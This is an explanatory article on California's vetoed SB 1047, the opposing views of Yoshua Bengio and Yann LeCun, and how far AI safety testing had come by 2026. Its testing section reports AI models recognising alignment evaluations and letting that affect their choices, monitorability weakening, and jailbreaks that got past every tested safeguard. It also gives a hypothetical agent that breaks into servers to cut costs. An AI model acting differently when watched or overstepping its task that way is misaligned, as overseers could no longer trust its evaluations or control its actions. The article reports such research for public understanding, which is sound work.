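# California's SB 1047 and the Disagreement Between Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun over Frontier AI Risk

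## The bill, the two scientists and the sides they took

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), it would have required developers to adopt a written safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed a different law, SB 53, which relies on disclosure.

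The bill divided AI researchers, including two who helped found the modern field. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, campaigned for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed it, as did the company.

### Basic terms

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the network and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the output. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and training one takes a great deal of computing power.

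Researchers measure that computing power, called training compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) and a training cost above $100 million. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system met both conditions.

Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Most people in the dispute called this "open source". Meta had gone further with it than its competitors, and by August 2024 users had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Start-ups rely on such models because many cannot afford to train their own from scratch, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could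 seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a user or withdraw the model, as it could if it kept the weights on its own servers and sold access.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can fine-tune it to add skills or remove its safeguards. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about how far the original developer should be held responsible for what those people do.

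### Bengio and LeCun

Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits them with breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing". Journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". They had known one another for decades. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, according to GeekWire's report on the award.

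Bengio stayed in academia and founded Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec. In 2023 he changed the direction of his research because private laboratories were advancing so quickly, as he explained at the launch of LawZero, a nonprofit he set up to develop AI that is safe by design. LeCun went into industry and spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

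Bengio's website lists him as a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-president and scientific director of LawZero, and scientific advisor of Mila. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio*. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 for his own start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman. According to Fortune (2025), the company aims to build "world models", systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan, whereas today's language models predict the next word.

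### From introduction to veto

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces the legislative record, which gives the dates of the votes. The public statements were made between those votes.

| Date (2024) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 February | State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
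| June | LeCun posts against it on social media |
| 25 June | Meta sends lawmakers a letter of objection |
| 7 August | Bengio, Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell write in support |
| 15 August | Bengio's article appears in Fortune; the Assembly's appropriations committee passes the bill, 11–3, with amendments |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 |
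| 9 September | The bill goes to Newsom; employees of AI laboratories write to him in support |
| September | LeCun posts against the bill's supporters |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Other sources give different figures for the Assembly vote. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, reported 41–9 that evening, and Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15.

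The lopsided Senate vote in May came before the largest companies had said much in public. They had spent most of the session "maneuvering in the background", as Korte and Gardiner (2024) put it in *Big Tech and the little guy*, an issue of Politico's California newsletter. By the end of August, the number of senators voting no had risen from one to nine.

Legislators amended the bill ten times between February and the final votes, including three times after Meta's letter. The August amendments dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. These changes complicate any comparison of the two sides, because Meta's letter, LeCun's June posts and both of Bengio's August statements concern drafts that were stricter in these respects than the bill Newsom received. LeCun's September posts came after the final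 text, but the passages that circulated are about the judgment of the bill's supporters and cite none of its provisions.

### Arguments without a debate

Bengio and LeCun each made their case on SB 1047 to other people rather than in a formal debate with each other, so readers have to compare their positions using separate statements.

Bengio's first major statement of the summer was a joint letter to Newsom and the leaders of the two houses, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and warned that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. A week later, Bengio published *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) in Fortune. He was responding to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former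 chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, who had attacked the bill in the same magazine. Bengio does not name LeCun, but his passage on open release answers an objection that LeCun had also raised in June.

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) collects posts in which LeCun made that objection. He asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" and argued that start-ups and academic research on large models both depend on open-source AI.

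LeCun made his sharpest remarks in September. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies had urged Newsom to sign the bill, and Hinton endorsed their letter. A day later, VentureBeat reported, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". VentureBeat presented the post as a reply to Hinton, but its wording fits the employees much better. Hinton had left Google the year before and Bengio worked for a university, so neither had an employer whose lead he could overestimate, and neither was inexperienced. LeCun's claim that the next steps are hard is relevant to Bengio's case, but the rest of the post explains why young engineers might be wrong and doesn't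 address Bengio's argument.

### LeCun's case and Meta's

LeCun was Meta's most famous scientist, but his posts and the company's letter overlap on open release and differ on most other points.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, signed the company's letter. Korte and Gardiner dated it to Tuesday 25 June and called it Meta's first public stand on a state's attempt to regulate AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quoted its main sentence, in which Sherman predicted that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe", endanger the open models that small firms rely on, rest on standards that did not exist, and fragment regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Sherman also wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely. Wiener replied the same day that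 the bill covered no start-ups and did not ban open sourcing.

Meta's complaint was largely practical. It agreed that the most capable models need care but objected to the bill's approach, above all because nobody had yet agreed on how to test a model for the dangers Wiener had in mind. LeCun's September argument is a forecast that progress will be harder and slower than the bill's supporters think, which would make their fears premature. Good, widely accepted safety tests would resolve much of the complaint in Meta's letter, but they wouldn't show whether LeCun's forecast was right. Rapid progress would be evidence against the forecast, even if Meta was right about the tests.

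LeCun partly distanced his argument from his employer's interest, writing in June that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." His claim about Meta is doubtful. Sherman complained in the letter of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", and Meta was the most prominent such provider among the large American developers, so it stood to bear directly any burden the bill placed on open release.

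### Connections on each side

Meta paid LeCun's salary while he campaigned against the bill, which Meta also opposed. Bengio's Fortune article ends with a note disclosing that Wiener's office "facilitated" it, without explaining what that involved. These connections probably explain less about the two men's positions than they seem to. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, already listed Bengio among the bill's supporters in mid-July, and the joint letter made most of the Fortune article's points a week before the article appeared. Wiener's staff may have helped with the article's placement or timing, but they are unlikely to have supplied Bengio's opinion.

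The better evidence for LeCun came later, because he has kept his view of the risk since leaving Meta. In October 2026 he still professed "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He is still not a disinterested party, since he runs an AI company and Meta remains a partner in it.

### The wider camps

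Besides Hinton, Bengio's allies included Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the field's standard textbook, and Lessig, a Harvard law professor. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, announced his support the day before the Assembly voted and called the decision a "tough call". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in June that this kind of regulation was premature. The company then asked for amendments and got several. In August it told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Fortune (2024) reported that the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting duties.

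OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules in place of state ones. Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarised the developers' common objection, that the law should deal with harmful uses of models rather than how companies build them. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the bill would stifle innovation and open source, and Li wrote the Fortune piece that Bengio answered. Several prominent Democrats broke with Wiener, including Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Both sides also had financial connections to interested groups. Lovely pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's start-up and held a stake in OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, received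 funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on the risk of human extinction from AI.

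## What the bill required and whether the safety tests existed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text of SB 1047, the final wording that both houses passed and sent to the governor to sign or veto.

### Which models the bill covered

Until 2027, a newly trained model counted as a covered model under the bill only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Developers had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost themselves, using average cloud prices when training began and leaving out salaries and data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the duties for it.

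Suppose a company plans to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, using computing worth $150 million. The bill covers that model, and the company's duties begin before training. A rival later starts a training run of the same size, but average cloud prices have fallen and the computing is now worth $80 million. The rival's model is exempt, even if its abilities are identical. A private discount would not have exempted the first company's model, because the bill used the market price of computing, not what the developer paid.

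The third case is a real model, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Meta had released openly when the legislature voted. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A standard rule of thumb gives the same answer: training takes about six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the network) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. This compute is 38% of the bill's limit, so the bill would not have covered the model whatever it cost. The cost could have been above or below the bill's $100 million threshold. Meta's documentation lists 30.84 million hours of chip time, which comes to about $62 million at $2 an hour and $123 million at $4.

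The same figures show that the $80 million case is plausible. At Llama's rate, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 81 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $80 million once the average price drops to a dollar an hour. The Assembly's privacy committee foresaw this in its June 2024 analysis of the bill. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute limit, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar limit, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the compute limit. The bill therefore would not have applied to any model Meta had already released, so Meta's objections were about its future models.

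### What developers had to do

The first duties applied before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by attackers with the skill and money of a foreign intelligence service, and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol and put senior staff in charge of it.

The protocol had to set out the company's protections and its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for catastrophes such as mass casualties. It had to explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had met them. The company would publish the protocol and send the state's Attorney General a copy. It could black out trade secrets, legally confidential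 information and anything that endangered public safety, but the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

Under the bill, each company would choose its own testing procedure, as long as it took reasonable care in doing so. The bill did not list specific tests or set a passing score.

Before releasing a model publicly, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards and ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. A laboratory that wanted to use its new model to write the company's software, for example, would have had to finish the assessment first.

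If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. No official had to approve a release in advance. State senator Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, contrasted this with licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to Congress. Under SB 1047, the developer first judged its own model's risk, and the Attorney General could later challenge that judgement in court.

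The bill also required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would see unredacted material and report on whether the company had complied, and the company would publish a redacted version of the report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General assessing what harm the model could do and how the protocol might fall short.

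The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Incidents included stolen or leaked weights, a failure of important controls, a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, and unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so an ordinary malfunction would not have counted.

The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest. They protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who used it. Separate rules required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers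 who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

### What the amendments removed

Amendments removed two of the most criticized parts of the bill before the final votes. One was the "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having any. The developer had to make this judgement before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a company could not make the judgement without first training the model.

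The privacy committee agreed that the timing made no sense. It also found it odd to exempt some models entirely when the bill assumed that models above a certain size were risky. Its June amendments abolished the exemption. The Chamber had been right about the contradiction, but removing it left industry with one fewer way to avoid the bill's duties, all of which now applied to every covered model.

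The other was the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was removed in response to people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The existing Government Operations Agency took over three of the division's tasks: updating the compute limit, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. A Board of Frontier Models would approve what the agency wrote.

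| Provision | Before the June hearing | After the June amendments | Enrolled text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited duty exemption | Available | Abolished | Abolished |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The same division, in the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board | No division; the agency writes the rules and a nine-member board approves them |
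| Outside audits | Optional accreditation scheme for auditors | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, with no certificate needed |

Two smaller changes in August affected the argument over testing. The June version required developers to identify, before training, specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough. Calvin explained that testing is often trial and error, so a company may not be able to name its tests that early. The amended bill required only a testing procedure before training and a record of the specific tests before release. It also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that depends on how carefully a company acted rather than how certain it could be.

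### Meta's objection and the answers to it

In a letter of 25 June, Meta wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. According to the Washington Examiner, Meta added that industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks and frameworks to use.

Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a similar argument in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were underdeveloped. She argued that the bill required companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist and based their liability on it. Her objection carried weight because she did not oppose AI regulation in general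 and supported the bill's whistleblower provisions.

Wiener replied four days later. He pointed to promises leading companies had made at the Seoul AI summit in May, and to draft guidance on dangerous misuse that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in July. If lawmakers waited for complete clarity, he wrote, the result would be "to never enact any legislation at all".

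Neither document fully answers the objection. NIST's document was only a draft, and it appeared after Meta's letter. In Seoul, Meta and other companies promised to assess severe risks and to set limits they would not exceed, but that promise is not evidence that anyone can measure those risks well. Still, Meta made it a month before telling California that the benchmarks for such assessments did not exist.

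Bengio wrote in August that the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks and run basic safety tests, and that its requirements closely matched commitments many of them had already made at the White House and in Seoul. On this reading, the lack of a standard was not an obstacle, because the bill did not require developers to meet one.

The enrolled text mostly supports him. It required developers to "consider" industry best practice and guidance from NIST and similar bodies, which is a weaker duty than the one Lofgren described. His account fits the June wording less well, because that version called for tests "sufficient" to give assurance. Meta was reading the June version, and its complaint was stronger against that text than against the bill Newsom received.

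Bengio's article also contains a tension. Immediately after describing the commitments as a point in the bill's favour, he wrote that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework". The bill let companies assess their own models, then had auditors, the Attorney General and the public review those assessments. That works only if outsiders can tell a good test from a bad one, which depends on the state of the science.

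The August amendments did not change Lofgren's mind. On 19 August, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat who had worked on AI policy in the House, wrote to the Assembly's speaker. They praised the new public reporting requirements but still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that specialists disagreed even about the field's definitions and scope (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

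### What testers could measure by 2026

Tests for dangerous abilities have advanced considerably since then. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas AISI examined, including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. The first two correspond directly to attacks on critical infrastructure and to biological or chemical weapons, which are both harms covered by SB 1047.

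Some of the results are numbers that a regulator could use. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of bypassing a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested in some way. Such measurements show which safeguards are stronger, but not how strong they must be for the remaining risk to be reasonable.

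This work covers two years of testing, so some of it was already under way when Meta wrote its letter. Meta's claim that there were "no existing benchmarks" was too strong in 2024 as a statement about testing in general, and it is wrong now. The claim was more defensible if Meta meant benchmarks that companies and governments had agreed to use to measure safety.

A release decision also needs an upper limit on what the model can do, which is harder to obtain than a score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to set one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its most difficult software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects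 lasting several weeks, but it based that view on the test results combined with past trends and information from Anthropic.

#### Testing how a model behaves

SB 1047 also covered harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. To assess that risk, a tester has to find out what the model would do as well as what it can do. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

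Anthropic now publishes long assessments of this danger. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out a chain of claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed is "very unlikely". Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

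That is useful support for Lofgren's view, two years after her letter. But this kind of reassurance loses value as models improve, and METR had been unable to find the upper limit of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covered. The review was also fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is stronger evidence about the quality of the company's argument than about the models themselves.

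Models have also become better at noticing tests. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, that behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also concluded that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

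A model might suspect a test and still act as it normally would, so suspicion alone does not show that its behaviour changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, then scores each test conversation for whether the model treated it as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored above the company's cut-off in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. Testers can't correct their results for the effect until someone measures it.

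In September, the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but she worries that people have started talking about audits before there is much of a standard to audit against.

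The objection has held up better for some kinds of testing than for others. Testing whether a model can help with weapons and cyberattacks is now a working discipline, with government staff and comparable results. Testing whether a model will misbehave on its own is still roughly where Lofgren said the whole field was in 2024, and AISI's December findings suggest that parts of it are getting harder.

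#### Self-assessment in practice

Bengio's claim that the bill matched what companies had already promised looks stronger now than it did at the time. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside frontier companies, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Meta had doubted in 2024 that anyone knew how to do such testing, but by 2026 it was voluntarily cooperating with some of it.

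These arrangements also show how much an outside evaluator still depends on the company. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days of access to run a few of its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

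METR later studied in more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even a threshold that a company has written for itself can be hard to apply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

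SB 1047 would have changed part of this. It would have given auditors a legal right to unredacted material and let the Attorney General read their full reports, so a company could have kept its secrets from competitors while still disclosing them to the state. Public disclosure would have changed less, because the bill allowed redactions for trade secrets, and much of what Anthropic withheld might have qualified.

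The audits would have contributed less to the underlying science. An auditor had to check whether a company had complied with the bill, which mostly meant whether it had a reasonable testing procedure and had followed it. The first audits were due to begin on 1 January 2026, but the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue the detailed rules for them.

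## Whether catastrophic harm was likely enough to legislate against

Every test, audit and report that SB 1047 required concerned what the bill called critical harm. Bengio thought such harm likely enough to justify a law. LeCun thought that people who expected it soon misunderstood the technology. Much of the public argument was about human extinction, but the bill's threshold was far lower, so its exact definition of critical harm matters in judging who was right.

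### What counted as critical harm

Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a harm counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or "materially enabled" it. The harm also had to fall into one of four categories.

| Category | What the model causes or enables | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties |
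| Cyberattack | The model attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for an attack | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage |
| Autonomous conduct | The model, acting with limited human oversight, does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage |
| Other | Another grave harm to public safety and security | Severity comparable to the rest |

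The bill put no number on "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether ten deaths were enough. The weapons category had no dollar threshold, so a radioactive device that made a business district unusable for years but injured few people would have had to qualify under the last category. The bill counted damage from a series of cyberattacks together. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California, so an attack on Britain's power grid would probably have fallen outside the cyberattack category.

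The bill excluded some harms even if they were large enough. The most important exclusion was for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the damage. Finally, the harm had to result from the developer creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

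Suppose a chatbot repeats a textbook's account of a nerve agent, and a reader uses it in an attack that kills hundreds of people. The deaths would be enough for the weapons category, but the exclusion for public information would apply because the attacker could have read the same page in a library. If the attacker's first attempt failed and the chatbot worked out what went wrong, the exclusion probably would not apply, because that answer would not be in any library. A model that combined facts from forty scientific papers into one working procedure would be a harder case. Each fact is public, but a court would have had to decide whether an ordinary person could have found and assembled them.

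If a model gave a hacker precise instructions for shutting down part of California's power grid, and the blackout caused $600 million of damage, the blackout would have been a critical harm under SB 1047 even though a human carried out the attack. It would not have qualified if it caused $300 million of damage and hurt few people, or if the model had only explained in general terms how grids fail. The bill exempted instructions copied from a published security report, but not instructions for exploiting a flaw the model had discovered.

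An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human help. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent breaks into other firms' servers to use their machines, causing $500 million of damage. The damage would probably have counted under the bill's autonomous conduct category, because breaking into computers is a crime when a person does it knowingly. If the agent had instead deleted its owner's records through an ordinary coding error, the loss would probably not have counted under that category, however large it was. The bill did not specify how a court should decide what a person in the agent's place would have intended.

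Zoe Lofgren, the California congresswoman, wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Wiener and two of the bill's co-sponsors told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction, and the bill's text supports them. Its weapons and cyberattack categories include harm that a malicious person could cause with a capable model that remains under human control.

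### Bengio's argument

In their August letter, Bengio and his three co-authors wrote that the nature and timing of the catastrophic risks were uncertain, but that the risks were "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary". They gave no figure for the probability.

The argument for the bill can hold even if the probability of catastrophe is low. A precaution is worth paying for if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose that complying with the bill costs a developer $5 million a year. If the danger is a $500 million cyberattack, compliance is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than a percentage point. For a disaster costing $10 billion, a reduction of more than a twentieth of a percentage point is enough. To reject the bill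 on these grounds, an opponent has to think that the danger is close to zero, that the precautions would barely reduce it, or that they would cost much more than supporters expected.

The letter answered people who wanted California to wait for better science. It described "a real possibility" that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades" if companies took no precautions. This timing mattered because regulation is slow. Even SB 1047's audit rules might not have been ready until 2027, so lawmakers who waited for clear evidence of danger would have gone without working rules for years after it appeared. The claim is hard to refute, though, because something can be a real possibility and never happen, and a risk can "emerge" without harming anyone.

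They also expected autonomous agents to compound the risks. They did not say how, but there are two plausible ways. An agent could do something harmful its operator never asked for, and a malicious operator could use many agents to do work that once needed a skilled team.

Their last argument was a reply to AI investors who said the bill rested on "science fiction scenarios". If that were true, they wrote, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, made the point more sharply in *In Support of SB 1047*. He argued that people who think it ridiculous that current AI could cause serious harm should not object to liability, because it has significant consequences only if such harm occurs.

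That reasoning holds for liability but not for the rest of the bill. As a commenter named Neil replied under Aaronson's post, companies would have had to file safety plans whether or not anything went wrong. They would also have had to pay for yearly audits and for security against foreign intelligence services. If the danger is imaginary, that money is wasted. Neil also feared that developers would copy one another's plans, because a company's best defence in court would be that it had done the same as everyone else, and that they could then all fail in the same way. The bill gave them some reason to copy, because a court judging a developer's care could compare its plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

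The "science fiction" argument therefore depends on compliance being cheap. Bengio called the requirements "light" in his Fortune article, and the letter pointed out that large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures. A company keeping those promises would have paid little extra. Lovely added that a start-up rich enough to train a covered model could afford to test it and report the results. Even the illustrative $5 million would add about 5% to the computing bill of the cheapest covered model.

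Opponents denied that the burden was small. The AI Alliance, a coalition that Meta and IBM launched, wrote of "undue burdens" on open-source development. Fortune (2024) reported in July that critics found the wording too vague for developers to know how to comply. In a post that month, which Fortune (2024) later reproduced, LeCun wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI and significantly slow down or stop AI innovation".

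Neither LeCun's post nor the letter gives an estimate of how large the bill's drawbacks would be. The two sides also had different drawbacks in mind. Bengio was thinking of the cost of tests and paperwork, which is small compared with that of a $100 million training run. LeCun was concerned about models that companies would decide not to release openly, a loss that can't be estimated from the price of an audit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, predicted that the stifling of progress would "fail to materialize" if it passed, but the veto left his prediction untested.

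### LeCun's argument

Some of the bill's opponents could be accused of inconsistency. Lovely observed that AI company leaders had talked of human-level AI within five years and of possible extinction, but that the industry then said it was too soon to regulate. He thought it very hard to argue both that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it could not enable a catastrophe. This criticism doesn't apply to LeCun, who doubted that current methods would produce human-level AI soon and doubted the danger as well.

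LeCun argued in his September post that the bill's supporters underestimated the difficulty of the next steps in AI and overestimated "their ability to make fast progress" (quoted in VentureBeat). His claim about speed is the easiest to check against later evidence.

LeCun gave his reasons more fully in talks and interviews. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that intelligence requires understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models had these abilities only in a primitive form or not at all. He held to this after the veto. Longterm Wiki's *Meta's Yann LeCun Says Worries About AI's Existential Threat Are 'Complete B.S.'*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, also records his view that language models lack fundamental capabilities.

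Part of LeCun's explanation was that text contains too little information about the world. He estimated that a large language model is trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes alone, some fifty times as much as the model. However, this comparison counts repeated data, since much of what a child sees is the same from one second to the next.

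LeCun also argued that language models accumulate errors because they write one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Because the formula assumes that the model never recovers, it doesn't describe a model that can run its own code, detect that it fails and fix it.

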